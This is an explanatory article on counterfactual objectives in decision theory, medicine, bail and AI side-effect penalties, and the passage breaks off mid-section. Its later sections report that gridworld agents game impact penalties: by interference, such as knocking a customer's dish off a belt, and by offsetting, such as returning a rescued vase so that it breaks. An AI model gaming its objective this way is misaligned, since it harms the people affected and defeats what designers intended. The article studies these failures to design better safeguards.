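# Objectives that score actual outcomes and objectives that compare with a counterfactual baseline

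## Two ways to score an action

An objective is a rule that scores each action so that a person or a machine can pick the one with the best score. Most objectives count results, such as the number of patients who survive at a hospital or the money an investor makes. These are actual-outcome objectives, because the score depends only on the action taken and what then happens. A counterfactual-comparison objective also depends on what would have happened under another action. Courts make that comparison when they ask whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. AI researchers have built it into penalties for side effects, definitions of harm, and rules for dividing credit among agents. The two kinds of objective often recommend the same action, but a simple medical example shows how they can disagree.

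### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction.

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients, and half of the remaining 40% recover unaided, so 80% survive. Under treatment 2, 80% also survive. An objective that counts survivors gives both treatments the same score, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer either.

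The treatments differ in how many patients die who would have lived without treatment. Treatment 1 causes no such deaths, since anyone who dies under it dies of the disease and would have died anyway. For treatment 2, the number depends on how many of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is independent of the natural robustness that lets half of all patients recover. Half of the allergic 20% would then have recovered, so 10% of all patients die from treatment 2 when they would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 also saves more people than treatment 1 does, so the same total number survive under both.

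Sorting patients by what would happen to them with and without treatment makes the difference visible. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, call the four types never survivors, responders, harmed, and always survivors. In the example their shares are:

| Type of patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies either way (never survivor) | 20% | 10% |
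| Lives only if treated (responder) | 30% | 40% |
| Lives only if untreated (harmed) | 0% | 10% |
| Lives either way (always survivor) | 50% | 40% |

Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have survived the disease, but they cite no survey. Someone who counts every life equally could see in the table that ten extra rescues per hundred patients offset ten extra deaths, and be indifferent between the treatments. The arithmetic does not settle that disagreement, but it shows that scoring actions by survival alone gives no reason to prefer treatment 1.

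### The terms

The action in the example is the doctor's choice among no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2. The outcome is whether the patient lives. Utility measures how good the outcome is for the patient, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the doctor knows about a patient, such as "give treatment 1 to everyone under sixty", and its score is an average over patients.

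Koch and Imai use losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. A standard loss has the form ℓ(*d*; *Y*(*d*)), where *d* is the decision and *Y*(*d*) is the outcome under that decision. A counterfactual loss depends on the outcomes under all the available decisions. Richens and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "factual" and "counterfactual" objectives.

A baseline is the state, outcome or policy with which the actual result is compared. If the baseline is the result of a particular action, that action is called the default action. In the count of patients killed by treatment 2, the default action was to give no treatment.

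Other defaults are possible, and they change the answer. Suppose a bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies. Richens and colleagues take the natural default to be no treatment, which is what the bystander chose, so the comparison yields no harm, only a failure to help. Now suppose a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 leaves the same patient untreated. The action and the death are the same, but the natural default is now treatment 1. The comparison therefore yields harm, because by the table above 30% of patients would die untreated but live with treatment 1. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They treat it as part of the question, just as anyone measuring a drug's effect must specify whether they are comparing it with a placebo or another treatment.

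### Only one outcome per patient

A patient's potential outcomes are the outcomes the patient would have under each available action. For a single treatment, statisticians write *Y*(1) for the outcome with it and *Y*(0) for the outcome without it. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension of it. Both outcomes are potential until the doctor acts, after which the one that occurs is factual and the other is counterfactual.

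Nobody can observe both the outcome of an action and what would have happened to the same person or thing without it. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, a test at the end gives the child's score, but the score the same child would have got from the standard programme stays unknown. Holland points out that even when someone flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on, concluding that the switch caused it requires assuming that the lamp would not have come on by itself at that moment.

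The usual way round the problem is to give up on individuals and compare groups. The average of the differences between two potential outcomes equals the difference between their averages:

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] = E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)]

We can estimate the two terms on the right from different groups of people. A randomised trial estimates the first from patients who got the treatment and the second from patients who did not. Both treatments in the example have an average effect of 30 percentage points (80% minus 50%).

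An average effect can be a poor guide to a single case. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. Calling heads and calling tails have the same expected winnings, so the average effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But a person who called heads and lost would have won $10,000 by calling tails, assuming the call doesn't change how the coin lands. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places questions about average effects and questions about single cases like this one on different layers of a hierarchy associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The layers are seeing, doing and imagining. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is a question about doing, while "what if I had acted differently?" is a question about imagining.

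Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that even a perfect experiment with unlimited participants cannot, in general, determine the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off. Statisticians say the share is not identifiable, meaning that the available kind of data and a given set of assumptions together leave it more than one possible value. If *s*₀ is the survival rate without treatment, *s*₁ is the rate with it, and nothing else is known about the patients, the share can lie anywhere from max(0, *s*₀ − *s*₁) to min(*s*₀, 1 − *s*₁). If 50% survive without treatment and 80% survive with it, the range is 0 to 20%. The treatment cannot have killed more than 20% because only 20% of treated patients die.

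The range is the same for both treatments because their survival rates are the same. A doctor could not learn from survival data alone that treatment 1 is at 0 and treatment 2 is at 10%. The 10% figure assumes that being allergic and being robust are independent. It would be 20% if every allergic patient were also robust and zero if none were, and survival would still be 80% in both cases.

Better information about patients helps, because Kallus's result makes an exception for cases where patients' recorded traits determine the outcome under one of the options. A blood test for the allergy would create such a case, since allergic patients always die under treatment 2 and the others always live. Researchers could then count the allergic patients who survive in the untreated group, who are the people treatment 2 would have killed.

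Assumptions can also narrow the range. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) does this by limiting how strongly a person's two potential outcomes can correlate. In the example, the upper limit falls from 20% to 10% if we assume that the correlation is not negative, meaning that patients who would do well untreated are no less likely than others to do well treated. No trial can confirm this assumption, because that would require seeing both outcomes in the same person.

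### Structural causal models

The survival rates do not show the mechanism behind them. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) illustrates why this matters with two party guests. Bob attends 90% of the parties Ann attends and skips 90% of those she skips. Tonight neither of them came. The probability that Bob would have come if Ann had depends on the reason for his exceptions, even though the attendance record is the same. If he misses some of Ann's parties because of illness or deadlines, the probability is 90%. If the exceptions occur only when he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of whatever she does, their joint absence proves that he is not angry tonight, so the probability is 100%.

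A structural causal model is a way of writing the mechanism down. It consists of equations that fix each variable from its causes, together with noise variables for everything the equations leave unexplained. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives a model with two lines, in which *x* is the severity of a disease, *y* the severity of a symptom, and the *u* terms are background factors:

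*x* = *u*ₓ
<br>*y* = β*x* + *u*ᵧ

To predict the effect of an intervention, one deletes the first equation and sets *x* to the chosen value. A counterfactual about a particular patient also requires working out that patient's noise from what actually happened and holding it fixed. For example, if β is 2 and a patient has *x* = 3 and *y* = 7, then *u*ᵧ must be 1, so if the disease had been at 5, the symptom would have been at 11. The model of the two treatments works the same way. Its noise variables represent whether a patient is robust, resistant to treatment 1 or allergic to treatment 2, and its equations determine from these who lives under each option.

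### Three places for a counterfactual

Designers have put counterfactuals into objectives in three ways, and only one of them separates the two treatments.

The simplest comparison is to subtract the baseline result from the actual one. Both treatments then score 80 − 50 = 30 points. Richens and colleagues note that maximising this difference picks the same treatment as maximising survival, because the same untreated survival rate is subtracted from every option. Subtraction matters when the baseline varies with the choice, or when subtracting it removes the contributions of others. Difference rewards, for example, credit one member of a team with the team's result minus the result if that member had taken a default action.

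Another way is to count only losses. Each patient's score is max(0, baseline − actual), which is positive only if the patient does worse than under the default action. Averaged over patients, treatment 1 scores 0 and treatment 2 scores 10%. This truncated difference distinguishes the treatments because gains can no longer cancel losses. However, it depends on both potential outcomes of the same person, which no trial observes together. The formal measure of harm uses this form, as do some penalties for side effects.

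The remaining option is to replace the actual outcome with the outcome in an imagined world. Koch and Imai discuss losses that judge a decision by the untreated outcome *Y*(0) alone. Under these losses, treating a patient who would have survived anyway counts as a false positive, whatever effect the treatment has. Both treatments again score the same, because half the patients would have survived without either. Replacement is more useful when the designer does not want the agent to gain from influencing the result. For example, a published price forecast can move the market, and scoring it against the price that would have arisen had nobody read it removes the reward for doing so. Designers also use replacement to score question-answering systems as if nobody read their answers, and in some objectives meant to remove the incentive to manipulate people.

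| What the objective counts | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual survival | 80% | 80% |
| Actual minus untreated survival | 30 points | 30 points |
| Losses relative to no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Untreated survival in place of actual | 50% | 50% |

The baseline in a measure of harm is meant to change which action scores best, but the word has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earn more reward. Many algorithms subtract a number, called the baseline, from the reward before each shift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this recentres the signal on what was expected and makes the updates less noisy. It leaves the average update unchanged as long as the number does not depend on the sampled action. In the training of language models, the number is often the mean reward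 of a group of responses to the same prompt. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this practice and identifies an exception to the rule about the average update. Training software often reweights responses that came from a slightly different version of the model, and when it caps those weights, adding a constant to every reward does alter the average update. Engineers regard that as a bias to remove, since this kind of baseline is meant to steady the learning.

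## When a comparison changes which action is best

Subtracting the untreated survival rate left the two treatments tied because the same number came off both. This holds for any baseline that the choice of action cannot affect. Write *U*(*a*) for the actual-outcome score of action *a*, and *B* for the baseline. Then for any two actions *a* and *a*′:

score(*a*) = *U*(*a*) − *B*
<br>score(*a*) − score(*a*′) = [*U*(*a*) − *B*] − [*U*(*a*′) − *B*] = *U*(*a*) − *U*(*a*′)

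Comparing outcomes with a baseline doesn't change which action is best on average if the baseline doesn't depend on the action, even if it differs from person to person and nobody knows its value. Regret, for example, is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one for that person. Suppose one patient would live 5 years on drug A and 8 on drug B, and another would live 10 years on A and 6 on B. Average regret is 1.5 years if both get A and 2 years if both get B. Average survival is 7.5 years and 7 years, so A is better by half a year on either measure. Koch and Imai mention regret as a prominent example of a counterfactual loss, but minimising average regret is the same as maximising average survival, because the best outcome available to a patient doesn't depend on which drug the doctor picks.

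In one case, subtracting a baseline can change which action is best even when the action has no effect on the baseline. A cautious agent that doesn't know which of two situations it is in might choose the action with the better worst case. Suppose action *a* scores 5 in both situations, while *a*′ scores 8 in the first and 3 in the second. The worst cases are 5 and 3, so the agent picks *a*. If the baseline is 7 in the first situation and 0 in the second, subtracting it leaves *a* with −2 and 5, and *a*′ with 1 and 3. The worst cases are now −2 and 1, so the agent picks *a*′. The baseline cancels when two actions are compared within the same situation, but their worst cases may come from different situations.

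### Weighing losses more than gains

Suppose a treatment raises survival from 50% to 70%. Out of every 100 patients, it saves 30 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. If deaths caused and deaths prevented count equally, treating scores 30 − 10 = 20. If a death caused by treatment counts four times as much as a death prevented, treating scores 30 − 40 = −10, so doing nothing, which scores 0, is better. A treatment with the same survival rates that saves 20 patients and kills none scores 20 however heavily caused deaths count.

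The baseline here is the untreated outcome, which the doctor's choice does not affect. It does not cancel when comparing treatment choices because each patient's baseline is subtracted from their actual outcome before the difference is weighted. When losses and gains have different weights, the average can no longer be separated into one term for actual outcomes and another for baselines.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, isolate the term that causes the trouble. Let *g* be the value of saving a patient, *l* the cost of killing one, *c* the cost of the treatment, τ its average effect on survival, and *e* the share of patients who live only if untreated. The advantage of treating over not treating is

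*g*τ + (*g* − *l*)*e* − *c*

With *g* = 1, *l* = 4 and a free treatment, this gives 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1 per patient, as before. When *g* = *l*, the middle term is zero, leaving an average effect that a trial can measure. Otherwise the answer depends on *e*, which a trial usually cannot determine. For these survival rates, Kallus's range for *e* is 0 to 30%, so the advantage of treating could be anything from +0.2 to −0.7.

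Ben-Michael and colleagues respond by choosing the policy whose worst-case shortfall against some comparison policy is smallest. The cancellation can fail under this kind of rule, and in the example the cautious choice depends on the comparison policy. If the comparison is never treating, the cautious choice is not to treat, because treating could turn out 0.7 worse. It switches to treating if the comparison is always treating, because withholding treatment could turn out 0.2 worse. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended rules varied substantially with both the weights and the comparison policy.

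### Baselines that move with the action

An agency has 100 places on a job-training course and can offer them in one of two towns. In the richer town 90 participants would find work, but 85 of them would have found it without the course. In the poorer town 60 would find work, including 30 who would have found it without the course. The richer town scores higher if the agency counts all participants who find work (90 against 60), but the poorer town scores higher if it subtracts those who would have found work anyway (30 against 5). The ranking can change because the baseline depends on which town the agency chooses, so it does not cancel when the two options are compared.

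The two objectives rank the towns the same way if the agency counts everyone eligible in both. Then 90 + 30 = 120 people find work if the course is in the richer town, and 85 + 60 = 145 if it is in the poorer town. The baseline is 115 either way, so subtracting it leaves the same gap of 25. In this case, comparing with the baseline corrects for an outcome measure that was too narrow. Difference rewards can serve a similar purpose in teams.

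An action-dependent baseline can also make training favour the worse action. In reinforcement learning, an ordinary baseline does not change the average update because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the probabilities of all actions add up to one. Raising some lowers others, so the effects of subtracting the same number from every action's reward cancel out on average. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out that this argument fails when the baseline varies with the action. Suppose two equally likely actions earn rewards of 3 and 1. Subtracting 2 from both gives 1 and −1, so training still favours the better action. Subtracting 3 from the better action's reward and nothing from the other's gives 0 and 1, so training favours the worse action.

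A baseline may be fixed by the time the agent acts and still depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a salesperson's bonus is proportional to the increase in sales over the previous year, and last year's sales were 80 units. The salesperson could sell 100 units this year and 110 next year, for increases of 20 and 10. Alternatively, the salesperson could put off 20 of this year's sales, losing 15 of them and making the other 5 next year. Sales would then be 80 and 115, for increases of 0 and 35. Under the second plan, the salesperson sells 195 units instead of 210 but earns a larger total bonus, because the increases add up to 35 instead of 30.

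Within each year, the bonus ranks actions correctly because last year's sales are fixed. A salesperson who cared only about this year's bonus would sell 100. The ranking is wrong for someone who plans ahead, because this year's sales are also next year's baseline.

### Which comparisons data can settle

The formula for weighted losses contained a quantity that no trial can measure in general. Koch and Imai worked out exactly which counterfactual objectives avoid this problem. Where a standard loss looks only at *Y*(*d*), a counterfactual loss over *K* options has the form

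ℓ(*d*; *Y*(0), …, *Y*(*K* − 1))

The risk of a policy is its average loss over the population. With a standard loss, the risk depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each option separately. The risk under a counterfactual loss can also depend on the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, meaning how often each combination occurs in the same person.

Suppose that in one population, half the patients survive whether or not they are treated, and the other half die either way. In a second population, half survive only if treated and half survive only if untreated. A trial in either population would find 50% survival in both arms. But treating everyone kills nobody in the first population and half the patients in the second. A loss that adds a penalty for killing someone who would have lived without treatment therefore gives treatment a higher risk in the second population, even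 though the trial results are the same.

Koch and Imai ask what can be learned under strong ignorability, a standard assumption with two parts. First, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision each person received is unrelated to their potential outcomes. This fails if doctors treat patients who look stronger in ways nobody records. Second, people with any given characteristics have some chance of receiving each option, since otherwise they would provide no outcomes to learn from for the option they never receive. A randomised trial satisfies both parts. Koch and Imai also assume that the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the option the person received.

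Their theorem states that under these assumptions the difference in risk between every pair of policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive in the potential outcomes. Leaving out recorded characteristics, an additive loss has the form

ℓ(*d*; *y*₀, …, *y*ₖ₋₁) = *h*(*y*₀, …, *y*ₖ₋₁) + *w*₀(*d*, *y*₀) + … + *w*ₖ₋₁(*d*, *y*ₖ₋₁)

where *k* is the number of options. Each *w* term may depend on the decision but looks at only one potential outcome. The *h* term may combine all the potential outcomes in any way, but it cannot depend on the decision.

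One direction of the proof is short. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each *w* term involves a single potential outcome. Researchers can estimate that outcome's distribution from the people who received the corresponding option. They cannot estimate the average of *h*, but *h* is a baseline that the action cannot affect, so its average is the same for every policy and cancels when one policy's risk is subtracted from another's. The theorem therefore guarantees that differences in risk are identifiable, which is enough to find the best policy. The risk itself is identifiable only if the loss can be written without *h*.

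For the other direction, take two options and the outcomes "lives" and "dies". Let *G* be the loss from treating a patient minus the loss from not treating the same patient, which may differ across the four types. Start with a population that contains all four. Now remove 1% of the population from the responders and 1% from the harmed, and add 1% each to the always survivors and the never survivors. Survival without treatment stays the same, because the harmed and the always survivors both live untreated. Survival with treatment also stays the same, because the responders and the always survivors both live when treated. No trial could detect the swap, but it changes the difference in risk by

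1% × [*G*(always) + *G*(never) − *G*(responder) − *G*(harmed)]

If the difference in risk is identifiable, the bracket must be zero. This happens exactly when *G* is the sum of a function of *Y*(0) and a function of *Y*(1). Setting *h* equal to the loss from not treating then gives the additive form. For more options and outcomes, Koch and Imai use linear algebra to cover every swap that leaves the outcomes under each option unchanged.

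The bracket gives a quick test of a proposed loss. Suppose the loss adds 4 for a death caused by treatment, subtracts 1 for a death prevented, and adds nothing for treatment itself. Then *G* is 0 for the always and never survivors, −1 for responders and +4 for the harmed. The bracket is −3, so the loss fails the test, as does any loss of this kind that weights deaths caused and deaths prevented unequally. Koch and Imai turn the general condition into a set of linear equations that a computer can check before anyone collects data, although the computation grows exponentially with the number of options.

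*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends the coherence of counterfactual preferences and, as part of that defence, restates additivity as a condition on preferences. An additive objective suits someone who cares what would have happened under each option but is indifferent to how those outcomes are correlated within individuals. Such a person would have no reason to treat the two populations above differently, but a doctor committed to doing no harm would. The theorem therefore rules out point estimates for objectives that express the doctor's preference, which motivates much of this work.

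The risk can still be identified under stronger assumptions. If the outcome is binary and the options can be ordered so that moving up the order never makes anyone's outcome worse, every counterfactual loss can be written in additive form. With two options, this means assuming that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, which rules out the harm by assumption.

### Why two options are not enough

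When there are only two options, every additive counterfactual loss leads to the same decisions as some standard loss. The decision depends only on the loss from option 1 minus the loss from option 0, and additivity means that this difference has the form *f*₁(*y*₁) − *f*₀(*y*₀). We can then use *f*₁ as the loss from choosing option 1 and *f*₀ as the loss from choosing option 0, and each depends only on the outcome of the option chosen.

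For example, suppose a doctor loses 1 point for not treating a patient who would die untreated, and 0.5 for treating one who would have lived anyway. If 60% of patients would survive untreated, treating everyone has a risk of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and treating nobody has a risk of 0.4. An equivalent standard loss is 1 for an untreated death, −0.5 for an untreated survival, and 0 for treatment whatever the result. Under this loss, the risk is 0 for treating everyone and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for treating nobody, so treating everyone is still better by 0.1.

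The rewritten loss is zero for treatment whether or not the patient survives, so the recommendation would be the same if the treatment were useless. Ordinary risk scores have a similar limitation when people use them to decide whether to intervene, because the scores predict only what would happen without intervention. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the outcome without intervention to judge bail decisions in a randomised trial, so setting cash bail for someone who would not have offended if released counted as a mistake. In the trial, giving judges recommendations from a risk-assessment tool did not make their cash-bail decisions more accurate.

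*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge also needs to know what bail would achieve. Of two defendants who would both offend if released, bail might stop one and make no difference to the other. The data come from a trial in Utah in which judges were given a risk score in some cases but not others. In 52.7% of the cases decided without the score, the judge set cash bail although the score would have recommended release. Police later rearrested 14.0% of these defendants. The records cannot show how many of the rest avoided rearrest only because of bail.

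Imai and colleagues use additive utilities to score both possible outcomes. When the only choice is between release and cash bail, this is equivalent to using a standard utility with different numbers, even if it is easier to interpret. They note that the difference becomes substantive with more options, such as release, low bail, high bail and detention without bail. The loss from choosing one option over another can then depend on what would have happened under a third option, and a standard loss cannot take that into account.

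### Release, supervision or detention

Koch and Imai illustrate this with a judge who can release a defendant, release the defendant under supervision, or order detention until trial. They assume that detention always prevents crime and divide a hypothetical group of defendants into four types:

| Type of defendant | Share |
|---|---|
| Commits no crime under any option | 20% |
| Commits a crime only if released without supervision | 25% |
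| Commits a crime only if supervised | 20% |
| Commits a crime unless detained | 35% |

So 40% would commit no crime if released without supervision, and 45% would commit none if supervised. A crime adds 1 to the loss, supervision adds 0.03 and detention adds 0.3. Under the standard loss, the risk is 0.60 for releasing everyone, 0.55 + 0.03 = 0.58 for supervising everyone, and 0.30 for detaining everyone, so detention is best by a wide margin.

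The additive loss includes a penalty for being harsher than necessary. Detaining someone adds *r* for each milder option under which that person would have committed no crime. Supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released without supervision adds *r*/10. The risk of release stays at 0.60, while the risk of supervision rises to 0.58 + 0.04*r* and that of detention to 0.30 + 0.85*r*. Detention is best when *r* is below about 0.35, supervision is best from there up to 0.5, and release is best above 0.5.

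Koch and Imai also consider a penalty *p* for harming the public. It applies when the judge releases someone whom supervision would have kept from crime, or supervises someone who would have stayed out of trouble if simply released. This adds 0.25*p* to the risk of release and 0.20*p* to the risk of supervision. With *r* = 0.4 and *p* = 1, the three losses give:

| Loss | Release | Supervision | Detention | Best option |
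|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.300 | Detention |
| Additive, with regret for needless harshness | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.640 | Supervision |
| Also penalising harm to the public | 0.850 | 0.796 | 0.640 | Detention |

The last row depends on the shares of the four types, which no court could learn from its records. Suppose instead that the shares were 40%, 5%, 0% and 55%. Then 40% would still commit no crime if released and 45% would still commit none if supervised, so the first two rows would not change. But in the last row, release would fall to 0.650 and supervision to 0.596, making supervision the best option. These are the only shares that fit the records if supervision never causes anyone to offend. A court willing to assume this could use the full loss.

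Raising the cost of supervision to 0.046 and the cost of detention to 0.64 would let a standard loss reproduce the additive row, but only for this group of defendants. Suppose that in another group 20% would commit no crime if simply released, while the figure for supervision is still 45%. With *r* = 0.4, the additive loss gives supervision a risk of 0.588 and detention a risk of 0.56, so detention is now better. Supervision and detention have the same results in both groups, so a standard loss must rank them the same way in both, whatever costs it assigns.

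A loss that includes regret is sometimes equivalent to a standard loss. Suppose the loss included a penalty of 0.2 for every unchosen option that would have prevented a crime, regardless of which option the judge chose. The total penalty would be 0.2 times the number of options that would have worked, minus 0.2 if the chosen one worked. The number of options that would have worked does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when decisions are compared, leaving a standard loss with a larger reward for success. Koch and Imai prove that, with binary outcomes, an additive loss is equivalent to a standard loss unless the penalty for missing some successful option depends on which other option the judge chose. The penalty does depend on this in the bail example, because a defendant who would have committed no crime if released adds *r* to the loss from detention but only *r*/10 to the loss from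 supervision.

Koch and Imai interpret the extra content as the difficulty of a decision. A standard loss measures accuracy, or whether the chosen option worked. An additive loss can also take account of how many other options would have worked. If most would have, a good result was easy to get and deserves less credit. If the judge found the only option that would have prevented a crime, the decision was hard and made a real difference. With *r* = 0.4, the additive loss is 0.3 for detaining someone who would otherwise have offended, and 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 for detaining someone who would have committed no crime under any option. The standard loss is 0.3 for both, because neither defendant commits a crime. "Difficulty" describes this example only loosely, since the added loss counts only milder options and so penalizes unnecessary harshness.

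## Penalties for side effects and the choice of baseline

Someone had thought to include needless harshness in the judge's loss, but the designer of a reinforcement learning agent can't list everything the agent might damage on the way to its goal. If the reward depends only on how quickly a robot crosses a room, the route with the highest reward may involve breaking a vase. AI researchers call such damage a side effect. In the late 2010s they began to discourage it with a general penalty for changing the world, which required them to choose a baseline to compare the changed world with.

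Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the resulting state, and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The function *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase because the detour reduces the task reward only slightly. It still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette no matter how large the reward.

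Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the unwanted behaviour they were testing for, and averaged each score over 20 training runs.

### The starting state and interference

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. It works well if only the agent causes change. To test it when other things also cause change, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. The belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. One route to the goal passes through the dish's square and knocks the dish off the belt, while another of the same length leaves it alone.

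Suppose the dish exists in half of all possible states, and the penalty is the share of all possible states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the customer eats it and nothing can bring it back. Half of all states are now out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5, even though the agent never touched the food. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt, the dish survives and the penalty stays near zero, so the agent does better by depriving the customer of a meal.

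This is interference, meaning that the agent stops changes it did not cause, because they move the world away from the baseline. With the starting state as the baseline, the two penalties that measure lost options in this way scored 0. They did worse than an agent with no penalty, which scored 0.8 because its reward favoured neither route and it usually took the harmless one.

### Inaction and offsetting

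The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In the restaurant, the customer eats the dish in that world too, so the meal no longer counts against the agent. Every penalty with this baseline scored close to 1.

A different fault appeared with a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. After the rescue, the vase is intact in the real world but broken in the baseline world, so the agent keeps being penalized for the difference.

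Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step on which the two worlds differ. If the agent leaves the vase safe and the worlds differ for the last 16 steps, its total is 50 − 16 = 34. If it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks and the worlds differ for perhaps 2 steps, so its total is 50 − 2 = 48. Undoing the effects of one's own action to bring the world back to the baseline is called offsetting.

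Agents with several of the penalties did this and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Penalties that count only states the agent can never reach again did not lead to offsetting. The agent can still break the vase after rescuing it, so the rescue makes no states unreachable and there is no penalty to offset. Penalties that also count states the agent now needs longer to reach did lead to offsetting, because breaking a rescued vase takes a few extra steps.

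### Comparing one action at a time

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing in place of its last action. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it receives a single penalty for the difference between lifting the vase and doing nothing, at the same moment as it collects the reward. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe, so doing nothing incurs no penalty and putting the vase back doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

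The table shows how the baselines performed with one penalty, discounted relative reachability, which counts both lost states and slower access to states.

| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 (interference) | High |
| Inaction | High | 0 (offsetting) |
| Stepwise inaction | High | High |

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged the world as they like it. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will make the world suit them. The stepwise inaction baseline allows for people who keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

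The simplest form of stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a safe vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is still intact, so there is little to penalise. By the time it breaks, the agent has a more recent action, and the vase would have broken even without that one, so the baseline includes the breakage.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent does nothing from some point on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase travels along the belt and breaks in the first rollout, and stays where it was in the second. The agent receives a penalty for this difference when it puts the vase on the belt.

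Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later moment, which leaves out anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead added up the value *V* of every state in a rollout, giving later states less weight:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × [*V*(now) + γ*V*(1 step later) + γ²*V*(2 steps later) + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, the rollout where the vase stays intact has a value of 1. The rollout where it breaks after two steps has a value of (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². The difference is γ², or 0.81 if γ is 0.9, so the agent receives most of the penalty for a broken vase while the vase is still intact.

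### Measuring the difference

The choice of *d* matters as much as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability. If an agent that heads for state *y* by the best route gets there from state *x* in *N* steps, then

*R*(*x*; *y*) = E[γᴺ]

This is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if the journey is long, and 0 if it is impossible. In the undiscounted version, it is just the probability of ever arriving. The unreachability penalty asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state *s*′ from the actual state *s*:

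*d*(*s*; *s*′) = 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′)

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and can later push it back. Even then the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. With this penalty, the agent scored 0 with all three baselines.

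Relative reachability looks at every state *x*, and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over *x* of max(0, *R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*))

A world with two vases has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, so relative reachability without discounting gives a penalty of 2/4. After breaking both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. In the box gridworld, pushing the box into the corner makes every state where the box is elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box sideways. Relative reachability scored close to 1 in this gridworld with every baseline.

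Attainable utility replaces states with goals. Let *V*ᵍ(*s*) be the most reward an agent could collect from state *s* if its goal were *g*. Then

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over *g* of |*V*ᵍ(*s*′) − *V*ᵍ(*s*)|

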